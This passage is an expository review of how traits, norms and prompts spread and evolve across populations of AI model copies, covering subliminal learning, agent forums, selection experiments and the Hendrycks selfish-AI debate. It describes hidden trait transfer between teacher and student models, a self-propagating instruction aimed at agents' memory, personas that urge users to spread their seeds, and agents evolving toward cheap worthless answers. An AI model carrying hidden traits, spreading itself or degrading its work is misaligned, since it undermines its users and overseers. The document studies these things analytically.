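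Griffiths and Kalish proved a more general result in 2007 for learners that follow Bayes's rule. Each learner has the same prior, P(h), which is how probable it considers each hypothesis h before seeing any data. It receives data d from its predecessor, adopts a hypothesis with probability P(h | d), and produces new data for its successor. Suppose that the predecessor's hypothesis is itself distributed according to the prior. The data then have the distribution

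P(d) = Σ_h P(d | h) P(h)

and the next learner's hypothesis has the distribution

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

which is the prior again. The chain therefore stops changing when it reflects what the learners expected all along, and under mild conditions it gets there from any starting point. As *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) puts the prediction, what the chain retains drifts away from the evidence. Perez and colleagues prefer not to assume that language models have priors in the sense that people do, which is why they define attractors by outputs alone.

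*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found that, as predicted, chains of models retrained on model output became more alike over ten generations when they began with different random seeds. A measure of the difference between their outputs, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. The chains converged on regular word forms, a narrower range of constructions and mostly subject-verb-object word order. Filtering the training text for quality, a form of selection, halved the speed of convergence.

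*Lost Before Translation* (2026) extended retelling to 100 steps and gave people either the original or the final version to read. It describes the chain as a filter whose effects readers may not notice, or may even prefer. Most of this research measures properties of texts, such as tone and length, which is a weakness because a note can become shorter and politer and still contain the one instruction that matters. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* notes that earlier chain studies had not used tasks with rules known to the researchers to test whether knowledge of a task survives.

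### Training on another model's output

Training can also pass on traits through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In a typical experiment, a "teacher" model has a system prompt saying that it loves cats, and the researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the prompt, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning. The teacher and student start as copies of one model, so a trait that existed only in the teacher's prompt has entered the student's weights.

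The shared starting point matters because a given weight has the same function in both models. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, transmission required the teacher and student to have the same base model or closely matched behaviour. They also proved a theorem about fine-tuned teachers. As Vo, Nguyen and colleagues explain it in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student away from the teacher on the measure used to train the teacher.

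The reasoning is short. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that turned the shared base model into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is a positive step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

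Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, even though the data consist only of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, it would have a different J, and the two changes could point in opposite directions. Copies of one model meet the theorem's condition because they share the same starting weights. But the theorem allows the overlap to be tiny, so it does not imply that a student will start talking about cats.

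A student model may inherit something like its teacher's trait rather than the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed the student's probability of giving each of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and the answers that gained most were often of a similar kind. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green by more than its preference for emerald.

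Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, question how general the effect is. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and common way of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights W₀ and trains only a small addition made of two thin matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α / r) B A

The rank r sets how much the addition can express, and α scales the addition. The researchers found that transmission was weak at low ranks, rose to a peak as the rank increased, and then fell. The peak was at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

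The transfer also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. One student was trained with the default system prompt of Qwen, the model family used here. It named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same prompt and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Switching off the trained addition at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

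Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive. According to Vo and colleagues, another group also found it reliably only with low-rank training (LoRA) but regards this as part of the mechanism. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Developers do use LoRA, so an effect confined to it could still matter in practice. For a population of copies, the effect's dependence on context seems more important, since a student could inherit a trait that appears only under certain prompts.

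Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through three lineages of ten generations. They trained each founder to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model for each generation on numbers generated by the previous model. The founders mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the base model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the founders'. When the researchers added that shift to the untrained base model, it mentioned owls even without the prompt.

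The researchers chose two of the three lineages' seeds because much of the founders' output passed the numbers-only filter, so the three lineages are not a random sample. The share that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% across eight founders that differed only in random seed, although all eight mentioned owls every time. The researchers also followed a lineage whose founder mostly wrote words instead of numbers, and the trait died out in that lineage. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait would eventually vanish or level off in the others.

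Vo and colleagues compare their results with a study by Roe and colleagues, who fine-tuned models repeatedly on ordinary text that openly showed a given trait. The seven traits tested usually decayed or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the writing got worse. Both studies restarted from the base model in each generation, which probably pulls every lineage back towards the base model's behaviour. Traits might accumulate if a developer kept training the same weights instead, because that would remove the pull.

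### Do norms spread between deployed agents?

Moltbook offers a test outside the laboratory, though its agents are not all copies of one model. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 days of activity by 179,062 agents, from January to May 2026. They focused on 42 of the site's topical forums and measured how similar in meaning the posts in each forum were from week to week.

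Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in eight. By one measure, the difference between the forums' vocabularies grew by 34%. Among agents active for at least 10 of the 18 weeks, the researchers found no significant convergence in any of the forums that had converged overall, so these changes may not reflect the growth of local customs, though they resemble it.

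The main change was in who was posting. A newcomer's first post had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum the newcomer joined and 0.34 to another forum picked at random. Agents whose posts fitted in well posted more often and stayed longer, for an average of 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4 weeks for the others. The forums seem to have become distinctive by attracting and keeping suitable members, without agents teaching one another anything.

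This is the most informative study of Moltbook so far, because it separates changes in agents from changes in membership. It does not completely rule out learning, though. A language model can adapt to a forum as soon as the forum's posts appear in its input, so a first post that fits in may already show the forum's influence. A first post about cryptocurrency in a cryptocurrency forum will also fit in because of its subject. Agents' public profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in fit, but the researchers could not see the system prompts. Similarity of language is also only a rough guide to whether agents share a norm.

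Two studies of the site's early weeks disagree about whether agents learn. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents hardly responded to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and that none had a lasting influence. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a month of data on 148,000 agents and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards, converge on their communities' norms and enforce them. Changes in membership could explain the convergence, but not the response to rewards or the enforcement.

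One post on Moltbook amounted to a direct attempt to start a chain of transmission. It asked agents to post in a particular forum, repeat the invitation in full and save the rule in their memory. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that a few agents reposted it, but seven bots posting at equal rates produced most of the traffic. There was no evidence that the request spread further from agent to agent.

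## When a population of copies changes, is it selection or drift?

Experiments on this question largely began with one that Vallinder and Hughes published in December 2024. Groups of twelve agents, all running the same model, played the Donor Game. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round the agents pair up at random. One agent in each pair, the donor, decides how much to give away, and the other, the recipient, receives twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles for twelve rounds and never meet the same partner twice, so a generous agent can't count on repayment from those it helped and can benefit only through its reputation. Donors see how much the recipient gave in the previous round, how much the agent who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

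Before playing, each agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. The agents had identical weights, so these first strategies differed only because of random sampling. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents moved on to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined them. The game continued this way for ten generations.

If every donor gave away everything, the average holding would be 15 units after the first round and double in each of the other eleven, reaching 30,720. No model came close to that total. The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with the researchers, gives rough totals of 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few hundred for Gemini 1.5 Flash and almost no growth for GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the share that donors gave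 away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o.

The averages cover widely different runs, and only three of the five Claude runs developed much cooperation. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group that starts below some threshold will inevitably end in mutual defection. The evidence is thin, because the two runs that failed would have had the two lowest starting rates one time in ten by chance. But if they are right, the random sampling of the first twelve sentences determined whether a group would be cooperating ten generations later.

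### Why did donations rise?

Selection could explain the rise in the Claude groups if generous agents ended up richer, which requires other agents to reward them or withhold gifts from stingy ones. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they beat. The same was true in two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak.

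Transmission bias fits their observations at least as well. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Doing so would have required comparing the strategies that new agents write against a fixed background population.

Vallinder said in the interview that when he gave every agent the same cooperative personality, GPT-4o agents cooperated far more, but their cooperation never grew over the generations. So a high starting level of cooperation isn't enough to make it grow. The growth must depend on something that differs between the models, such as how they treat free riders or how they rewrite advice, and the experiment doesn't show which.

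Chance is also hard to rule out with five runs per model. In a second version of the game, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy some of the recipient's. Claude groups did better in this version, although Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. That is between two and four punishments across all five runs, which contain 3,600 encounters, or twice that if one counts both of the games that each generation played. The mere possibility of punishment may have changed the agents' strategies, or the better results may be due to chance.

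### Twenty copies in a market

Pilgrim and colleagues designed their October 2026 market experiment with this problem in mind. In each of 25 rounds, twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each copy started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. Its replacement got a rewritten version of a prompt belonging to one of the five most profitable survivors. Sonnet 4.6 also rewrote the prompts, following an instruction to vary the text. The instruction didn't mention arithmetic or money.

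A third condition had no money. Two randomly chosen agents left in every round, and rewritten prompts from other randomly chosen agents replaced them. This neutral control keeps variation and inheritance but removes selection, so any consistent trend must come from the rewriting. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
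| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |

The founders did badly because of the payment rules. With fines for errors, an agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even, and the founders got 37% right. With charges for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the founders used about three times as many. Even in the last round of the token market, the average answer cost 60 units more than it earned, so the population was probably still changing when the experiment stopped.

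The evolved prompts are easy to interpret. Those from the market with fines included "Work through each problem step by step" and "you think out loud". Those from the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Drift cannot plausibly explain these results. It has no preferred direction, so it should raise accuracy in some runs and lower it in others, but no run in either market went against the trend. Repeating the experiment is therefore a good test for drift, but it can't rule out transmission bias, which pushes every run the same way. The neutral control tests for that bias.

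### How much did rewriting contribute?

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the control, where nothing rewarded it. Pilgrim and colleagues do not count this change as significant, because the p-value was 0.117 after they adjusted for running twelve tests, but they say they can't rule out some bias in the rewriting. There probably is one, since accuracy fell in at most two of the ten control runs, and a model asked to vary a one-line prompt could easily tend to add advice about being careful.

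The Price equation gives a rough estimate of its size. About 48 agents joined each control run after the start. Each was one rewriting further from the founders than its parent and made up a twentieth of the population, so by the end the average prompt had gone through about 48/20 = 2.4 extra rewritings. The 29-point rise therefore works out to about 12 points per rewriting.

Far fewer agents went bankrupt in the market with fines, so only about 19 joined each run, which amounts to a little less than one extra rewriting per prompt. The same bias would explain about 11 of the 57 points that accuracy gained there, leaving about 46 for selection. In the token market, the bias would have raised accuracy by 29 points, but accuracy fell by 27, so selection must have lowered it by about 56. These figures assume that every rewriting has the same average effect. That can't be quite right, because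 rewriting "Do not write a single word" presumably has a different effect from rewriting the bland prompt that all founders came from. The token market is still the stronger evidence for selection, because selection there had to overcome the bias.

Rewriting can also make a population more uniform, which an observer could easily mistake for one successful variant taking over. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models rewrite small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They ran chains of 300 steps and accepted every valid change, so nothing was selected. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variety came from swapping details, such as left for right. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with new random code, did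 not converge this way. Prompts are less constrained than programs and may vary more. But the result means that a loss of variety is poor evidence of selection. It also means that a model may produce fewer distinct variants for selection to act on than one would expect from the number of rewrites.

### Why accuracy collapsed when only tokens cost money

Nobody in the token market charged for mistakes or rewarded them, yet accuracy fell to 10%. Biologists call this a correlated response to selection. Darwin noted that pigeons with feathered feet have skin between their outer toes, and warned that a breeder who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly change other parts of the animal unintentionally.

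In the market experiment, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was nearly as strong in the neutral control as in the markets, so it comes from the model and the task, not from selection. A language model multiplies five-digit numbers much more accurately if it writes out the steps, which takes more tokens.

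The selection term of the Price equation shows how this drags accuracy down. Let t be the number of tokens an agent uses and a its accuracy, and suppose that its expected number of descendants falls steadily with token use:

w = c − b t

where c and b are positive constants. Accuracy doesn't appear in this formula. The covariance that determines how selection changes accuracy is nevertheless

Cov(w, a) = −b Cov(t, a)

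which is negative whenever agents that use more tokens are also more accurate. The change lasts because both traits depend on the prompt, which the next agent inherits.

This happened without any agent knowing the payment rule. The agents received no feedback, had no memory of earlier rounds, and weren't told that they could go bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts didn't know the rule either. The rule affected the population only by determining which agents went bankrupt and whose prompts were available for copying. Searching the agents' transcripts would not reveal a plan to save money by giving worthless answers, because an agent told to be a silent calculator was only following its instructions.

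The collapse was so large largely because of the set-up. Pilgrim and colleagues switched off the model's extended thinking and gave it only a tool for submitting answers. An agent with a calculator could have been both brief and right, and the correlation might have mostly disappeared. The experiment also establishes a correlated response in only one direction. Token use rose in the market that fined errors, but it wasn't significantly higher at the end than in the neutral control (443 against 383), so rewriting alone might explain the rise.

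The general point applies beyond arithmetic, though. Most companies pay for tokens, and many tasks are harder to check than a multiplication. If being thorough uses more tokens and nobody measures thoroughness, copying the cheapest prompts could reduce it without anyone intending to. People disagree about how serious a threat this kind of evolution poses outside the laboratory.

### How many founders does chance leave?

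The researchers knew every agent's parent, so they could also count how many of the twenty founders still had descendants at the end. Lineages die out under drift as well as under selection, so this count should be compared with the number of founders expected to have surviving descendants by chance.

The easiest way to work this out is backwards. Take the N agents in the final population and trace each one's ancestry towards the start. Some of these lines of descent merge on the way, when two agents turn out to have a common ancestor. Suppose that k separate lines remain at some point. One step further back, an agent joined the population as the offspring of another. Two lines merge at this step if the newcomer is on one of them, which has probability k/N, and its parent is on another, which has probability (k − 1)/(N − 1). So the chance of a merger at each replacement is

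k(k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

*Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) derives an equivalent rate for the Moran model, a standard model of drift in which individuals die one at a time and the offspring of randomly chosen others replace them. The average wait for a merger is one divided by this chance. Adding up the waits from N lines down to K gives a simple formula, because 1/(k(k − 1)) equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k and nearly everything cancels:

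N(N − 1)(1/K − 1/N) = number of replacements

With N = 20 and 48 replacements, K is 5.7. Averaging over all possible histories of exactly 48 replacements gives 5.9. The control runs ended with an average of 6.7 founding lineages. An average over ten runs should typically differ from the expected value by about 0.4, so 6.7 is somewhat high but compatible with drift.

| Condition | Replacements per run | Founding lineages expected from drift | Founding lineages observed | Share of agents in the largest lineage |
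|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 18.6 | 10 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 48.5 | 6 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 48.0 | 6 | 6.7 | 32% |

The token market lost nearly all its founding lineages, and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder. So few agents went bankrupt in the market with fines that drift should have left about ten lineages, but only 5.1 remained. The control kept 6.7, so comparing the two directly understates how many lineages the market with fines lost beyond what drift would explain.

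The missing lineages do not prove that selection acted on the prompts, because the rules of the market would have eliminated some of them anyway. Only the five most profitable survivors could become parents, and if a few agents do all the reproducing, lineages disappear faster even when those few owe their position to luck. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* gives a formula for populations in which each generation replaces the last one. If ν is the number of offspring that an individual leaves, and the average is one, then two randomly chosen members of the new generation have the same parent with probability

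E(ν(ν − 1)) / (N − 1)

The numerator is the variance of ν, so lineages are lost faster when reproduction is more unequal. The consistent direction of change across the ten runs is better evidence for selection than the lineage counts.

### Drift in small teams

Suppose one agent in a team of N agents acquires a new instruction that does not affect how often anyone copies its prompt. If no further rewriting changes the instruction, it will eventually either disappear or spread to the whole team, and the chance that it spreads is 1/N. This is because the share of agents with the instruction starts at 1/N, and drift does not change its expected value. Since the share must end at either 0 or 1, its expected value equals the chance that it ends at 1, so that chance is also 1/N.

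For an instruction that does affect copying, the Moran model gives the chance of taking over as

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

Here r is the rate at which others copy agents with the instruction, relative to agents without it. The table compares instructions that make copying 10% less likely (r = 0.9), have no effect (r = 1), or make it 10% more likely (r = 1.1). The last column uses the founders formula with K = 1 to give the average number of replacements before drift alone leaves the whole team descended from one founder.

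| Agents in the team | Takes over if 10% worse | Takes over if neutral | Takes over if 10% better | Replacements until one founder's lineage remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 20% | 24% | 16 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 5% | 11% | 361 |
| 1,000 | Practically never | 0.1% | 9% | About a million |

In a team of five, a mildly harmful instruction is almost as likely to spread to every agent as a mildly helpful one, so finding that all five follow an instruction tells you very little about whether it works. In a team of a thousand, a new instruction that has spread to everyone is very unlikely to be harmful. Even there, an instruction with a 10% advantage usually disappears by chance while only a few agents have it.

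The number of replacements matters as much as the size of the team. When Claude agents wrote a compiler, 16 worked at a time, over nearly 2,000 sessions. Those agents shared their files, but if each new session had instead inherited its notes from one randomly chosen agent, all the notes would have descended from a single founder's after about 225 replacements, early in the project.

Neutral changes accumulate at the same rate in a team of a thousand as in a team of five. If each new prompt acquires a neutral change with probability u, a generation of N prompts produces N × u new variants, each with a 1/N chance of spreading to the whole team. The Ns cancel, so neutral changes take over at a rate of u per generation.

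A large team of copies can also drift as fast as a small population. If an operator picks one prompt and starts a thousand instances from it, they all have the same single parent and inherit its oddities. Biologists handle such cases by calculating an effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as fast as the real one. For copies of an AI model, this number probably depends more on how many prompts people choose from than on how many instances they run.

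### Luck in conversation

Chance works in a similar way when copies influence one another by talking. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, modelled a naming game in which each agent holds a probability for every possible name. A speaker draws one name from its probabilities x_S, and the listener shifts its own probabilities x_L towards what it heard:

new x_L = (1 − α) x_L + α y

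Here y is the name heard, written as a probability of 1 for that name and 0 for the others, and α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the listener adapts. Suppose every agent is equally likely to say "Dog" or "Cat". If speakers could transmit their full probabilities, nothing would change. But a speaker has to say one word, so an arbitrary choice becomes evidence for the listener, who is then more likely to repeat it. Tanaka calls the result memetic drift and proposes it as the baseline that any explanation based on selection has to improve on.

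In the model, agreement ranges from 1/2, when the group is evenly split between two names, to 1, when everyone always uses the same one. The first exchange in an undecided group of N agents raises agreement by an average of α²/(2N²). One exchange therefore has ten thousand times less effect among 800 agents than among 8, so even a slight preference has time to decide the outcome. Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o are consistent with this. Results varied from run to run in groups of eight, while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat". Flint and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

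Tanaka says the large groups are in a "selection" regime, but the term covers any systematic preference for one of the names. It would include a tendency to say "Cat" more often than one has heard it, which is a transmission bias rather than selection. Comparing groups of different sizes can separate luck from bias, but telling whether the bias comes from copying or from selection still requires a neutral control.

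### Who supplied the goal?

Pilgrim and colleagues present their market as showing that evolution can happen under one set of conditions. They used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds in a pilot. Their agents never traded or communicated. The researchers compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm, a long-established engineering method in which a program repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best.

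*In Search of Machine Normativity* extends its criticism of the naming game to other experiments with groups of language models, where the researchers also supply both the game and the goal. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to maximize the units they held after the final round. When agents with those instructions learn to reward givers and shun free riders, they are largely doing what formal models of cooperation predict from the payoffs. The paper contrasts this with an agent that buys supplies for a company. That agent may be told to "get a good deal" and may also try to be helpful to the seller's agent, but nobody assigns a score to either goal.

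Only half of this criticism applies to the market experiment. Its agents weren't told to earn money or stay solvent, so they weren't pursuing a goal the researchers had given them. But the researchers still decided what would bankrupt an agent and whose prompt would replace it. Outside the laboratory, people drop some prompts and copy others for reasons they may never write down, and without knowing those reasons, it is much harder to predict which traits will spread.

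## Who or what selects among copies?

Selection on AI models can be tightly controlled, as in training, where a developer chooses the scoring rule and can inspect the result. It would be almost uncontrolled if software copied itself from computer to computer without permission. Selection by companies and users, who decide which prompts, personas and models to keep, falls in between. Good experiments exist on controlled selection, but the debate about uncontrolled selection rests mostly on analogies with animals.

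### Training on a model's better answers

Developers often train a model by having it attempt the same problem several times. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization, the model writes a group of answers and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / sd r

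Here r_i is the reward for answer i, sd r is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and A_i is the answer's "advantage". The program adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Biologists describe competition between types in a large population with a similar formula, the replicator equation:

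dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄)

In biology, p_i is the share of the population that is type i, r_i is that type's growth rate and r̄ is the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average become more common. For a model, p_i can stand for the probability that it gives answer i, and r_i for the reward that answer receives.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem. The first is wrong and the other two are right, so the average reward is 0.5.

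| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | +1 | +0.15 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | +1 | +0.10 |

The average reward rises at a rate of 0.25, which is also the variance of the rewards. The probabilities of the two right answers grow by the same proportion, so their ratio stays at three to two. Eventually the model gives the second answer 60% of the time and the third 40%.

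Training follows the replicator equation exactly only under strong assumptions. Suppose the model has a separate score s_i for each answer, with p_i proportional to exp(s_i), and each update adds a small amount ε(r_i − r̄) to that score. The update then multiplies p_i by about 1 + ε(r_i − r̄), as the equation requires. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only the speed, which doubles in this example. The groups must also be large enough for their averages to be reliable, and the rewards must not change during training.

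Standard training methods depart from these assumptions. They raise the score of a common answer faster than that of a rare one, because the model produces the common answer more often. If each score changes at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), the second answer's probability initially grows at a rate of 21% and the third's at 16%, although both are right. By chance, the third answer would be missing from a group of eight about one time in six, and the update would then not reinforce it directly. A real model also has no separate score for each answer. All its answers depend on the same weights, so an update that makes one more probable can change the model's answers to unrelated problems.

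The larger difference from biological evolution is that neither the winning answers nor the instances that wrote them have offspring. The training program uses the answers to change the weights that all instances share, and every later instance loads the new weights. The copies are identical to one another both before and after the update, so the process is more like one animal learning by trial and error than like a species evolving.

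Differences between instances that come from random sampling normally disappear when the instances end. But if one instance happens to write a better answer during training, the update can make that kind of answer more likely in every future copy. Training can therefore change a population of copies even when there are no heritable differences among them.

### Predicting what a judge will do to a model's values

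Developers increasingly have models write and select their own training data. In 2026, a researcher on a five-week course tested whether the Price equation could predict how this changes a model's values. The researcher first fine-tuned two small open models to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept two, and the researcher trained the model on those two. Separate prompts then measured how strongly the model still held the value.

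The covariance in the Price equation is a product of three quantities:

Cov(w, z) = corr(w, z) × sd(w) × sd(z)

Here z is how strongly an answer expresses the value, and w is 1 if the judge keeps the answer and 0 otherwise. If the judge always keeps two answers out of six, sd(w) is constant, so only the spread of z and the judge's agreement with the value can vary. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and z. The researcher multiplied the spread by the agreement to predict how far the kept answers would differ from the average. This needs no further multiplier because the best two of six scores average about one standard deviation above the mean if the scores follow a bell curve. With a spread of 0.3 and an agreement of 0.5, the kept answers should average about 0.15 higher in z than all six.

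Across 367 rounds, this product accounted for 80% of the variation in the actual differences. Training then moved the model roughly to the average of the kept answers. Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.431 for a prediction of no change.

The Price equation is an accounting identity, so these results could not have confirmed or refuted it. The experiment found that spread and agreement stayed steady enough to be useful for forecasting, though they were not always steady. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it is judging, and training changes those answers. In one set of runs that differed only by random seed, this made the value rise in some runs and fall in others.

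The researcher also intervened in two runs. In one, a value had stopped changing because the model's answers had become too alike, and it started changing again after the researcher mixed in answers from the original model. In the other, a risk-seeking model started becoming more cautious when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always chose the safer answer. These results suggest that a developer could steer a model's values by changing either the judge or the variety of answers, but each intervention was tested in only one experiment, both models were small, and the training runs were short.

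### What operators and users keep

After training, people select among prompts, personas and whole models. An operator might copy a prompt because it saves money. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment, the rules did this automatically. Users may have other reasons for their choices, including affection.

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who regarded GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another campaign to keep it, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

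Users' attachment apparently kept GPT-4o in service for another six months. If this was selection at all, it was selection among models, because the users' campaign could not favour some copies of GPT-4o over others. Staying in service also isn't the same as having descendants. But OpenAI said that feedback from these users had shaped the personality of later models, so engineers may have preserved some of what the users liked. One episode cannot establish that users' preferences generally have this effect, especially when a single company made every decision.

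A persona is a character that a model takes on in conversation. Users can preserve one by saving the prompt or conversation that produced it. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), Adele Lopez described personas, mostly in GPT-4o, that seemed to encourage users to spread them. These personas often talked about spirals and awakening. Their users posted manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and shared "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat.

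Such a persona could evolve much as a chain letter does. Suppose a user posts a seed, a stranger pastes it into a new chat, and the resulting persona asks the stranger to post the seed again. Seeds that produce more insistent requests would leave more descendants. This could happen without any instance wanting anything and without any change to the weights.

The evidence doesn't show that this happened. Lopez found the cases through public posts, so users whose personas never encouraged them to post were much less likely to be noticed. That alone would make personas seem to promote their own spread more than they do. It is often unclear whether the user or the model came up with the idea of posting. Copies of one model can also produce similar personas independently, just as separate groups in the naming game settled on the same letter.

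A better test would give seeds and comparable ordinary prompts to fresh instances, then count how often the persona appears and how often the replies include a request to share it. Researchers would also have to track which seeds people repost, because selection requires some seeds to spread more than others due to their content. Without those numbers, the personas could result from selection, from a tendency built into GPT-4o, or from users copying one another's interests.

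### Does natural selection make AI selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks started much of the current debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The argument has three main premises:

1. AI systems differ, people copy some of their features into later systems, and some systems spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions hold.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Animals do help relatives and partners who may return the favour, but neither exception is likely to protect people from AIs far more capable than themselves.
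3. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the most effective AI agents and give them more control, and those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Hendrycks concludes that AI will probably evolve towards selfishness and the domination of humans. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept the first premise in a minimal sense, but point out that Lewontin's conditions hold regardless of who or what does the selecting. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. They mainly object to the second premise. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and often kill dogs that attack humans or stop those dogs from breeding. The dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have, yet selection has made them less aggressive.

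Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only if selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent guides it. This seems right, so meeting Lewontin's conditions is not enough to make AI selfish. As they acknowledge, domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

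*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) makes a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment. Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them.

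Boudry responded in the essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a shorter letter to the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. The two sides disagree, for instance, about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that repeatedly modify themselves. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that it is a case of breeding, because the agents reproduce largely according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

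### How much do breeders control?

The third premise concerns competition. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries. Passengers prefer safe airlines, regulators set standards, and accidents are expensive. Legal settlements after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed failures in Pan Am's security, contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works inside.

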